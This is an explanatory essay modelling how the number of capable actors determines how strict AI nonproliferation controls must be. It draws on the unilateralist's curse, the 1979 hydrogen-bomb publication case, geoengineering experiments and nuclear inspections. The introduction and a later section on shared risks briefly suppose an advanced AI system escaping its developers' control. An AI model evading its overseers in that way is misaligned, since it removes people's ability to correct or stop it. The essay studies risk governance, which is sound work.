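# How the number of actors able to build dangerous AI sets the strength of nonproliferation needed

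## What the number of capable actors has to do with the strength of controls

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep a dangerous technology from spreading to people, firms or states that might do great harm with it. The best-known example is nuclear nonproliferation, in which a treaty, international inspections and export controls have helped hold the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Researchers now propose similar measures for artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that a sufficiently capable system could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developers' control.

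*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes regimes ranging from today's light regulation of companies to a worldwide halt on advanced AI development, backed by controls on computer chips. How strong a regime a society needs depends partly on how dangerous the technology is and partly on how many actors could build it. A loose agreement might be enough for five capable actors and fail for five thousand, even if the five thousand are no worse on average, mostly because each additional actor adds another chance that someone will break it.

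### Actors, risks and regimes

A capable actor is a person, firm or state that could build or obtain the dangerous technology if nothing stopped it. N is the number of capable actors. Knowledge alone does not make an actor capable. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2018) counts only those who can both make a weapon and deliver it on the scale required. He therefore estimates that about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilization with nuclear arms, although many more know roughly how such weapons work.

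Some capable actors are reckless and take a large risk of causing a catastrophe they do not want. Others are malicious and want to cause mass harm. The rest mean well and take ordinary care, but they can still cause a disaster by wrongly judging a step to be safe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization, even if they suffered greatly for it, the "apocalyptic residual", and he thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. At one in a million, a random group of five people would almost never include such a person, while a group of five million would include about five.

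Per-actor risk, written a, is the yearly probability that one capable actor causes a catastrophe if no regime restrains it. It includes every cause; Sotos mentions hatred, folly, mental illness and equipment that does not fail safely. For malicious actors, it helps to separate how often they attempt a catastrophic attack from the chance that an attempt succeeds, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) does for non-state groups. A low chance of success has kept the risk from biological weapons down, since groups that tried mostly found the weapons too hard to build and use. An AI system that explained the hard steps would improve the odds of those already trying and add some people to N who could not have tried before.

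Tolerated risk, written R\*, is the yearly probability of catastrophe that society is willing to accept. Some older industries set a number for the risk they tolerate, but AI has no such figure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that AI developers name a level of risk they commit not to exceed, and notes that none had done so explicitly. Most developers rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model skill that trigger extra safeguards, but these don't specify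 how much risk remains.

Surveys give some idea of how much risk from AI people would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, and that half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 61% of the national security experts surveyed put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI.

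R\* has to be a limit for the whole world, because limits on individual actors do not bound the total risk. If ten developers each keep their own yearly risk to 0.1%, the world faces a yearly risk of about 1%. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that the total can rise unnoticed if developers judge a new model only by the risk it adds to what is already on the market.

A nonproliferation regime's coverage, written c, is the share of catastrophic attempts or projects that it stops. Its leak rate, 1 − c, is the share that it misses. A strong regime has high coverage. A regime's invasiveness is how much monitoring and restriction it needs to achieve its coverage.

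### The basic relation

Suppose a regime stops a share c of attempts. Each capable actor then still has a yearly probability a(1 − c) of causing a catastrophe, and a probability 1 − a(1 − c) of not causing one. If the actors' risks are independent, the chance that all N get through the year without a catastrophe is that second number multiplied by itself N times. The yearly risk is whatever is left:

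R = 1 − (1 − a(1 − c))^N

When the result is small, a few per cent or less, two catastrophes in one year are so unlikely that the actors' risks simply add up, and the formula shrinks to

R ≈ N · a · (1 − c)

Setting R equal to the tolerated risk and solving for the leak rate gives the most that a regime may miss:

1 − c = R\* / (N · a)

If N · a is no larger than R\*, the right-hand side is 1 or more and society needs no regime at all.

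The table assumes a per-actor risk of 0.1% a year and a tolerated risk of 0.1% a year. These are round numbers chosen to make the pattern easy to see, not estimates for any real technology.

| Capable actors (N) | Yearly risk without controls | Leak rate allowed | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100% | none |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

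On the same assumptions, five actors would make one catastrophic attempt every 200 years on average, so the regime would need 80% coverage and could miss one attempt in five. Five thousand actors would make about five attempts every year, so the regime would need 99.98% coverage and could miss only one in 5,000. Catching four cases in five is an ordinary goal, although few human institutions achieve it.

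A stricter R\* raises the required coverage in every row. If the tolerated risk were one in a million a year, a single actor with a 0.1% risk would already require 99.9% coverage, and a thousand such actors would require 99.9999%.

The per-actor risk is the hardest input to estimate because published forecasts give the total risk. In the Institute for Security and Technology survey, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. Spread evenly over the years, 5% is about 0.2% a year. If five developers account for all of that risk equally, each contributes 0.04% a year, compared with 0.004% if there are fifty. Other forecasts don't give a date. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting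 the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%.

Versions of this relation have already been published. Sotos gives the probability that a civilization survives y years as (1 − P)^(E·y), where E is the number of entities able to end it and P is the yearly risk from each. He then derives the civilization's median survival time. His formula has no term for coverage and represents defences as a reduction in E. In *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) apply the same expression to accidents in virus laboratories.

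Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, come closest to the full calculation. They count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to make nuclear fuel but have no weapons, and give each a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret weapons programme, which makes the chance of an attempt somewhere about 5% a year. If inspectors detect about 90% of attempts, the chance of an undetected one is about 0.5% a year, though a hidden programme is still some way short of a catastrophe. Excluding programmes that began before 1991, they find two discoveries from 1991 to 2024, or about 0.06 a year, which fits their 5% reasonably well. Two cases are little evidence, however, and the record leaves out any programmes that were never discovered.

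### Fewer actors, safer actors or a tighter regime

The short formula is a product, so halving any one of its factors halves the risk. In the row with 100 actors, the regime leaks 1% and the risk is 0.1% a year. Keeping 50 of the 100 from becoming capable, making all 100 half as dangerous, or raising coverage from 99% to 99.5% would each cut the risk to 0.05%, so a government can choose the cheapest of the three.

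When the chance of catastrophe is high, halving the number of uncontrolled actors or the risk each one poses reduces that chance by much less than half. Five thousand uncontrolled actors with a per-actor risk of 0.1% make a catastrophe within the year 99.3% likely, and halving either number only lowers that to 91.8%. Bostrom similarly expects that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from technologies that make mass destruction easy by only perhaps 5 or 10%, because it is uncertain how destructive such technologies would be. One person might be able to kill a million people or everybody, so the number of attackers needed to bring down civilization could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, and halving the number of attackers would seldom determine whether civilization survives.

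Real actors also differ in how much risk they carry, so a is an average that can hide large differences. If 90 of 100 capable actors are careful and carry a risk of 0.01% each, nine are reckless at 0.5%, and one is malicious at 5%, the average is almost exactly the 0.1% used in the table. But the 90 careful actors contribute 0.9 percentage points to the yearly total, the nine reckless ones 4.5, and the malicious one 5. Finding and stopping the malicious actor would therefore reduce the total more than removing all the careful ones. Sotos points to the limiting case, in which one entity acquires the technology in order to use it. That entity's risk is 100%, so the total risk is 100% however well everyone else behaves.

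A regime can also change the behaviour of the actors it watches. Allison and Herzog assume that states become up to four times as likely to start a secret programme once the technology for hiding one is clearly ahead of the technology for detecting it. In their scenario with the fastest AI progress, this response raises the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years from 0.40 to 1.44. If they are right, a weak regime both misses more attempts and encourages more of them. Strong detection, in turn, deters states because they have a great deal to lose. It has much less effect on the apocalyptic residual, whom Bostrom believes deterrence would fail to stop even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught.

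### Separate and shared risks

The basic relation assumes that the actors' risks are independent, so one actor causing a catastrophe does not change the chance that another will. If 100 actors each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%.

Suppose instead that nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous. There is a 10% chance that it gives every actor a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. Each actor's overall risk is still 1%. But the chance of no catastrophe is now about 90%, because the technology is probably harmless, and if it is dangerous, at least one actor will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

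Engineers who assess nuclear power plants also have to account for failures with a shared cause. Several backup pumps look very safe if they are assumed to fail separately, but one shared fault can disable them all. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such common-cause failures as important contributors to plant risk. A shared cause raises the risk with backups because harm occurs only when all of them fail. With capable actors, one failure is enough, so for a given chance of failure per actor, a shared cause lowers the risk of harm by making failures more likely to occur together.

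AI seems to carry both kinds of risk. The risk that developers lose control of a system much more capable than people is largely shared, since a control method that fails for one firm will probably fail for others that use it. The risk that a group decides to build a weapon is mostly separate for each group.

Without controls, the two cases differ greatly. As the number of actors grows from 100 to 1,000, the chance of escaping catastrophe falls from 37% to almost zero in the separate case but stays at 90% in the shared case. Yet both cases need the same coverage to reach a low tolerated risk. For R\* = 0.1%, the separate case allows a leak rate of 0.1%. The shared case allows the same rate, because it leaves a risk of about 1% in the dangerous world, and the chance of living in that world is one in ten. The possibility that the technology is harmless is therefore a reason to be less alarmed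 about an uncontrolled world, but a regime that aims at a low risk must still be just as strict. That possibility does make research valuable, because anyone who learned that the technology was harmless could drop the controls.

### Controls in order of invasiveness

The means of raising coverage fall into a rough order, from the least intrusive to the most:

1. Voluntary restraint: actors hold back from building or releasing something because they judge it too dangerous, and nobody checks.
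2. Agreements between states: governments promise one another to limit or forgo the dangerous work, and each looks out for cheating by the others.
3. Licensing and chip tracking: an authority decides who may run dangerous projects and keeps a record of who holds the advanced chips that such projects need.
4. Monitoring of computers in use: inspectors or built-in devices check what those chips are doing, so that a permitted data centre cannot quietly run a forbidden project.
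5. Surveillance of individuals: the state watches everyone closely enough to interrupt an attempt, in the extreme through what Bostrom names the "High-tech Panopticon", where each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones.

More invasive controls do not always cover more actors. When the actors are few and have much to lose, their own fear can help restrain them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states and finds conditions under which the leader, afraid of catastrophe and fairly sure of winning, chooses to pause. Under other conditions, fear of the rival drives both into a ruinous race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates when a state would be tempted to cheat. If a race without coordination carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a state values winning 1.5 times as much as cooperation, it would need odds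 of about 3 to 1 on victory before breaking the agreement made sense. If it values winning at least twice as much as cooperation, cheating becomes very tempting.

These results depend on players fearing the catastrophe and being able to watch each other, and neither is assured with thousands of private actors. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world output. Money may therefore be a smaller obstacle than the risk that the system is abused or that a single state refuses to join. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a country that declined to monitor its own citizens would leave everyone else exposed.

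## The unilateralist's curse among well-meaning actors

Even if every capable actor means well and takes ordinary care, the chance that one of them does something disastrous grows with their number. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this effect the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several people can act alone in a way that affects everyone. If the action would do more harm than good, one person who overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm, even if all the others judge it correctly.

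One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people there could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two sent from England, expecting that a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin wanted some hunting and a touch of home, so he was hardly malicious. He may have been no more careless than his neighbours, but he judged the introduction of rabbits more favourably than they did.

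### The model

The model has N actors who all want the common good and differ only in what they believe. A possible step has a true value V\*, which is positive if the step is good for the world and negative if it is bad. Each actor's estimate of this value is V\* plus a random error, and the actor takes the step if the estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V\* is negative, an actor holds back as long as her error is not large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which has probability F(−V\*). If the errors are independent, the probability that somebody takes the harmful step follows in the same way as the basic relation:

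P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

Here 1 − F(−V\*) takes the place of the per-actor risk a, and there is no regime. The one difference is that P is the risk per decision, not per year. If ten decisions come up in a year, the yearly risk is up to ten times as high.

Suppose the errors in people's estimates follow a normal curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. V\* is then measured in units of the typical error, so a step with V\* = −1 does net harm about as large as a typical error. The table gives the probability that somebody takes the step.

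| Capable actors (N) | V\* = −1 | V\* = −2 | V\* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 29% | 4.5% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.54% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.67% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 74% |

The more obvious the danger of a step, the more actors there can be before one of them is likely to take it. The chance that at least one does reaches 50% at about four actors for V\* = −1, about 30 for V\* = −2 and a little over 500 for V\* = −3. If society accepts a 1% chance that the step goes ahead, then for V\* = −1 a regime has to stop 98.7% of attempts when there are five actors and 99.7% when there are twenty. For V\* = −3, no regime is needed with five actors, but one has to stop about 93% of attempts with 100 actors and more than 99% with 1,000.

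In the model, five actors are far less likely to miss a good step than to take a bad one. If V\* = +1, they miss it only if all five wrongly think it is bad, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. The group therefore leans towards action even though no individual member is biased that way.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that P rises towards 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the step is so bad that no possible error could make it look good. A general tendency to pessimism lowers each actor's chance of a mistake, but a large enough N offsets this.

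### The most optimistic estimate decides

The model's structure comes from the winner's curse, a problem in auctions. Bidders for an oil field may estimate its value correctly on average, but the highest bidder, who wins, is usually the one who overestimated most and so overpays. With more bidders, the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value. For normal errors, it is on average 1.16 above the true value with five bidders and 1.87 above with twenty. So when V\* = −1, the most hopeful of five actors will on average value the step at about +0.16, and the most hopeful of twenty at +0.87.

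The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group's majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. At V\* = −1, each actor is right 84% of the time. A majority of five is then wrong only 3% of the time, but if each of the five can act alone, the same opinions lead to the harmful step 58% of the time. Adding members therefore makes a harmful decision less likely under majority rule, but more likely when the most optimistic member can act alone.

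### When actors share their errors

Experts read the same papers and learn the same methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the correlation between any two actors' errors is 0.5, meaning that half of the variation in each error is common to everyone. The chance that somebody takes a step with V\* = −1 is then 41% for five actors instead of 58%, and 65% for twenty instead of 97%. If all errors were identical, the chance would be 16% for any number of actors, because they would all make the same decision.

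Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make averaging estimates less effective as a remedy. With independent errors, five actors who average their estimates get the sign wrong 1.3% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 10%, and consulting more people cannot bring it below about 8%, because averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares.

The size of the errors also matters. If the typical error doubles, a step's V\* goes from −2 to −1, and the chance that at least one of five actors takes it rises from 11% to 58%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, expects disagreement to be especially wide about rare disasters, because there is little data on them and people fall back on theoretical models that give very different answers.

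### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who acts for the common good and knows that others could take the same step should become less willing to act alone. The reduction should be large enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. The table compares several ways of doing this for five actors with independent errors and V\* = −1.

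| Rule | Chance of the harmful step | What the actors must know |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 58% | nothing about the others |
| One member decides for all | 16% | who decides |
| Each acts only if her estimate exceeds about 1.1 | 8% | how many actors there are |
| Majority vote | 3% | who the others are |
| Everyone shares evidence and averages the estimates | 1.3% | what the others know |

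Sharing evidence gives the best result, but the actors have to find each other first. Sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous, as when scientists must decide whether to publish a method for making a virus more contagious. People who have seen the same facts also often disagree.

Actors can reduce the curse without communicating if each requires a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high, assuming that V\* is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so good and bad steps are equally common. A lone actor should act on any estimate above 0, while two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four for one above 1. When V\* = −1, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four actors takes the harmful step from 50% to 9%. However, the four also miss 6% of steps with V\* = +1, up from almost none.

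This remedy depends more than the others on knowing N. If the four actors are really part of a group of twenty, all using a threshold of 1, the chance of the harmful step is 37%. An actor who underestimates how many others there are will be too bold, and in secret or fast-growing fields she could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

The actors can also leave the decision to one member or to an institution. In the model, it hardly matters which member they choose. Bostrom and colleagues use the tallest person as an example, though they don't expect anyone to adopt that rule. Following an existing law or professional custom is more practical and doesn't require counting the actors. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the safety problems. The moratorium held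 until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. Laws work less well across borders. If every country regulates its own laboratories, the country with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to allow it, so N falls only to the number of countries. For V\* = −2, going from 1,000 laboratories to 20 governments still leaves a 37% chance that at least one of them permits the step.

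Where no institution exists, the actors could hold a vote, or each could imagine one and act only if she thinks most of the others would approve. To imagine the vote, she needs only a fair idea of what the others believe. It is less clear who should vote. People who thought a technology harmful may never have learned to build it, so those who can build it may be unusually optimistic about it. A vote among them would then be skewed by that optimism.

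All these rules depend on actors who care about the common good. A malicious actor has no reason to defer to a vote against causing harm, and a selfish one may break the rule for profit or for fear of losing a race to rivals. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a geoengineering project when one of them has already decided to go ahead regardless of the result. The other four can exclude that nation from the vote, but doing so would not stop the project.

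When there are many actors, a voluntary norm can fail even if almost all of them follow it. Suppose 990 of 1,000 well-meaning actors obey a vote against a step with V\* = −1, and the remaining ten follow their own estimates. The chance that at least one of the ten takes the step is 82%, even though 99% compliance would be remarkable in most professions.

### Would rational actors correct themselves?

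One objection is that the curse affects only people who reason badly. A rational actor would notice that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, which would probably mean that the others have seen discouraging evidence. She should therefore hold back even when her own evidence is good. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody ever acts, so the others' inaction reveals nothing about their evidence, and she might as well trust her own again.

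Well-meaning actors can limit the unilateralist's curse by acting on good evidence only some of the time. In the 2013 version of "The Unilateralist's Curse", Bostrom and colleagues describe actors who each see a red or a green light. Green means that the step is good, but the light is right only 75% of the time. The best rule is to act on a green light with a probability that falls as the number of actors rises.

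Suppose fifteen such actors each see a green or red light that correctly shows whether a step is good or bad 75% of the time, and that good and bad steps are equally likely and equally important. If everyone who sees green acts, a bad step goes ahead 99% of the time. Under the best rule for actors who don't communicate, each acts on a green light only about 15% of the time. Bad steps then go ahead 43% of the time, and the group misses 18% of the good ones. With a majority vote, the group would wrongly take fewer than 2% of bad steps and miss fewer than 2% of good ones. Rational actors who don't communicate therefore avoid near-certain failure but still do badly.

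Many people don't make the correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) revisits an experiment by Holt and Sherman (1994) in which a buyer bids for a company without knowing what it is worth to its owner. The company is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the owner, who was simulated by a computer and accepts any bid above his own valuation. An accepted bid therefore suggests that the company is worth relatively little. When the owner's valuation could lie anywhere from 1.50 to 6.00, the rational bid was 3.00, and a buyer who overlooked what acceptance implies would bid 3.56. Participants bid even more. In a second version, the same oversight leads to bids that are too low, 0.81 instead of 1.00, and participants bid less than 0.81. Eagerness to win can't explain the low bids, but overlooking what acceptance implies can explain both results.

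Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that people can apply the rational remedy. It requires each actor to express the value of a step as a single number, and to know how many other actors there are and how widely their opinions vary.

### The hydrogen-bomb secret

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* prepared an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine's editors believed secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons and that publication would benefit the country. The government believed publication would help other states build the bomb, and went to court to block it.

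In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren read statements from experts on both sides and concluded that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions". He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because that takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country some time. He based his decision on the unequal harm from the two possible errors. Wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, which a later court could repair, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He issued an injunction against publishing the technical parts.

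The injunction failed because the magazine was not the only actor able to publish. By Warren's count five countries had the hydrogen bomb, and officials could suppose that only their governments knew the secret. But according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Morland had no security clearance and no access to restricted data, and if he could work out the secret, so could others. According to MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The government classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it.

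Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the bomb in a letter to another senator. The Press Connection, a small newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published the letter in full on 16 September, as *The Progressive* recounts in *Wrestling with Leviathan*. Littlewood's *H-bomb secrets and prior restraint* notes that the government had given up its case by the time the Chicago Tribune printed the letter too. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

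The government had fully restrained one actor and almost none of the others. It probably also increased the number of attempts, since the magazine describes nuclear "hobbyists" who set out to prove that the supposed secret was no secret. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publication was a mistake, which in their model means that the sign of V\* is unknown. But the outcome would have been the same if V\* had been strongly negative, because once enough people could publish, Warren's judgement no longer decided whether the information came out.

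### Laboratory tests of acting alone

The closest laboratory experiments concern solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. One country could afford to do this alone. Economists use the term "free driver" for a country that does more of it than the others want, by analogy with the free rider, who contributes too little.

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested this with 144 students in Bologna, who played in two-person teams. In each round, every team chose how many units to produce, and the total affected everybody. Some teams earned the most if the total was 2, others if it was 6, and others if it was 10. A team lost 4 points for each unit it produced and 10 points for each unit by which the total missed its ideal. The instructions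 did not mention the climate.

In groups of six teams, with two teams preferring each of three totals, the best total for the group was 6. The groups produced 9.8 on average, almost exactly what the most eager teams wanted, and those teams produced 86% of it. The groups earned 82% of what they could have earned. In groups of two, the more eager team also largely got the total it wanted.

Some groups could also cancel out other teams' production, as a country might release substances that warm the planet again. The average total fell to 5.97, very near the optimum, but earnings fell to 34% of the best possible. The teams spent heavily on opposing each other and still hit a total of 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. Groups of two lost 8% of the possible earnings by missing the target, and groups of six lost 44%. Letting actors block each other by force is evidently a poor substitute for a rule about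 who decides, and it gets worse as the number of actors grows.

Paying the most eager actors to hold back did not help much. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023) let the other teams offer the most eager ones money to produce less. Even with simplified rules for making offers, payments were made in only 48% of cases in groups of two and 28% in groups of six. Many offers would not have benefited both sides, and teams did not take up some that would have.

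These experiments confirm that the most eager actor sets the outcome, but they don't test the curse itself. The teams knew exactly what they and the others wanted, so they differed in interests, whereas the actors in the model differ in judgement. The experimenters also fixed the range of ideals in advance, so no team in a group of six wanted more than 10, which was already the highest ideal in most groups of two. In the model, a larger group is more dangerous because it will probably contain a more extreme opinion by chance, but the experiments didn't allow for this.

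### Do institutions already handle it?

Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks society already manages most cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch dangers. Most new business ideas are probably worthless, yet an economy gains from people trying them. He also finds it hard to imagine a single city cooling the planet against the rest of the world's wishes, since governments would negotiate long before that.

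Armstrong's examples all have coverage, meaning that something stops a mistake after someone has made it. He names three kinds of case where coverage is missing or weak: small chances of extreme harm, areas that governments barely regulate (as with leaded petrol in the 1920s), and new technologies. He thought that future artificial intelligence would belong to all three. Publishing a powerful model's parameters has the same structure, because nobody can undo it.

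Hornbein (2020) makes a more sweeping objection, based on history, in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. He lists people who did great good by acting against those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. He argues that fear of punishment, group loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back too much, and that a principle of conformity would hold them back even more.

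Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. They admit that their principle might have done harm if people had always followed it, and in the 2013 version they call its apparent implication for Galileo embarrassing. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority, which is weaker in science today. Another possibility they raise is that humanity was lucky. If the separate decisions amounted to one large bet on science and innovation, a single good outcome would explain why so many of them turned out well.

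Some of Hornbein's examples fall outside the model, which assumes that all the actors are trying to promote the common good. The slaveholders whom Tubman defied did not have that aim. Hornbein may well be right about most ordinary innovations, because the harm from a bad idea is usually limited and someone can correct it. But a nonproliferation regime deals with the few steps whose harm might be catastrophic and permanent, and a record of many small gains gives little reassurance about those steps.

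Hornbein makes an exception for weapons technology, but says its dangers are so well understood that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The table for V\* = −3 partly supports him, since with five actors, at least one would take such a step less than 1% of the time. But with 1,000 actors, at least one would take it 74% of the time. And the people who published the secret of the hydrogen bomb believed they were doing good.

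The 2013 version raises another difficulty, which is that learning to act together makes groups more powerful, including some that should not be. Mafia bosses who each defer to the majority will have a more stable cartel. Officials who each defer to their colleagues will never reveal a government's wrongdoing the way Daniel Ellsberg did when he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues suggest counting the opinions of outsiders too, which might have given Ellsberg a majority. That works less well for dangerous knowledge, because outsiders would have to learn the secret to judge whether to release it.

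### When one actor can block a good step

The curse also works in reverse. If a good step needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic actor decides whether it happens. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) analyzes this case formally and finds that someone proposing a joint project to several parties faces the same problem as if they were proposing it only to the most reluctant one.

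The probabilities are the same if the sign of V\* is reversed and all the actors must agree. With V\* = +1, the chance that at least one refuses is 58% for five actors and 97% for twenty. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are in this position because each can veto a resolution, although national interest accounts for some of their vetoes.

This is a problem for nonproliferation because an institution meant to restrain many actors often needs those actors' consent. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) notes that an agreement between sovereign parties needs every signature to come into being, while almost any such agreement lets a single party withdraw. Suppose a treaty is clearly good, with V\* = +2, and twenty states must all sign. Each has only a 2.3% chance of misjudging it, but the chance that at least one refuses is 37%. The others could go ahead without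 a state that refused, but that state would remain free to take the step the treaty forbids.

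## Nuclear weapons as they are and as they might have been

Nuclear weapons show how much a treaty can achieve even when some states refuse to sign it. In the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Yet only nine states have the bomb, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

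Few countries have nuclear weapons, partly because of diplomacy and partly because the material is hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large and costly plant. If there had been a much simpler way to cause a nuclear explosion, millions of people could have built an equally destructive weapon, and a treaty among governments would have done little to stop them.

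### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing how far a country could get toward building a bomb without secret information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, the laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb using only published literature. A third joined them later. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no weapons designer could give away an answer through a facial expression.

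The Nth Country Experiment took about three years. The physicists chose a plutonium design over the simpler uranium one used at Hiroshima, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. The bomb they designed would have fit in an aeroplane or a lorry and exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. James Frank, a weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. But the number of people in that top quarter was still far larger than nine, the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

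Making the fissile material was a much bigger obstacle than designing the weapon. The report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build, roughly $600 million in today's money, and $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), a post on a nuclear secrecy blog, adds that drawing up a design is far easier than making the material, casting the explosives and assembling the device without dying in the process.

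Building a bomb would be much easier for someone who already had the plutonium. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the American bomb designer Ted Taylor, who believed that such a person could make a crude bomb with explosives and a few things from a hardware store. So the capable actors are mainly those who can produce fissile material, plus anyone able to steal it.

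Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, feared that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, counted only seven after 35 years, including India and Israel. Kennedy's forecast implied 11 to 16 newcomers, and only three appeared. If he was right about what would have happened without controls, they prevented about three-quarters to four-fifths of the cases. That probably overstates the effect of the controls, because some of those states may never have wanted a bomb, and Kennedy had a reason to stress the danger, since he was defending his efforts to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests.

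### What inspectors see and what they miss

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly watch sites that states declare. They put seals on material, install cameras and check operating records. Some states' intelligence services look for undeclared sites with satellites and intercepted communications. Allison and Herzog explain that both concentrate on fissile material because enriching uranium or extracting plutonium takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, but a state can assemble the finished weapon in a small laboratory that outsiders would struggle to find.

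Inspections are weakest at detecting what states do not declare. Before 1991 inspectors largely missed an extensive secret programme in Iraq, and North Korea's activities soon afterwards showed how hard it was to check that a declaration was complete. The IAEA then gained wider inspection rights in countries that accept the Additional Protocol. Later discoveries included a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan and secret work in Iran. Each discovery led to better detection, but only after somebody had evaded the existing methods.

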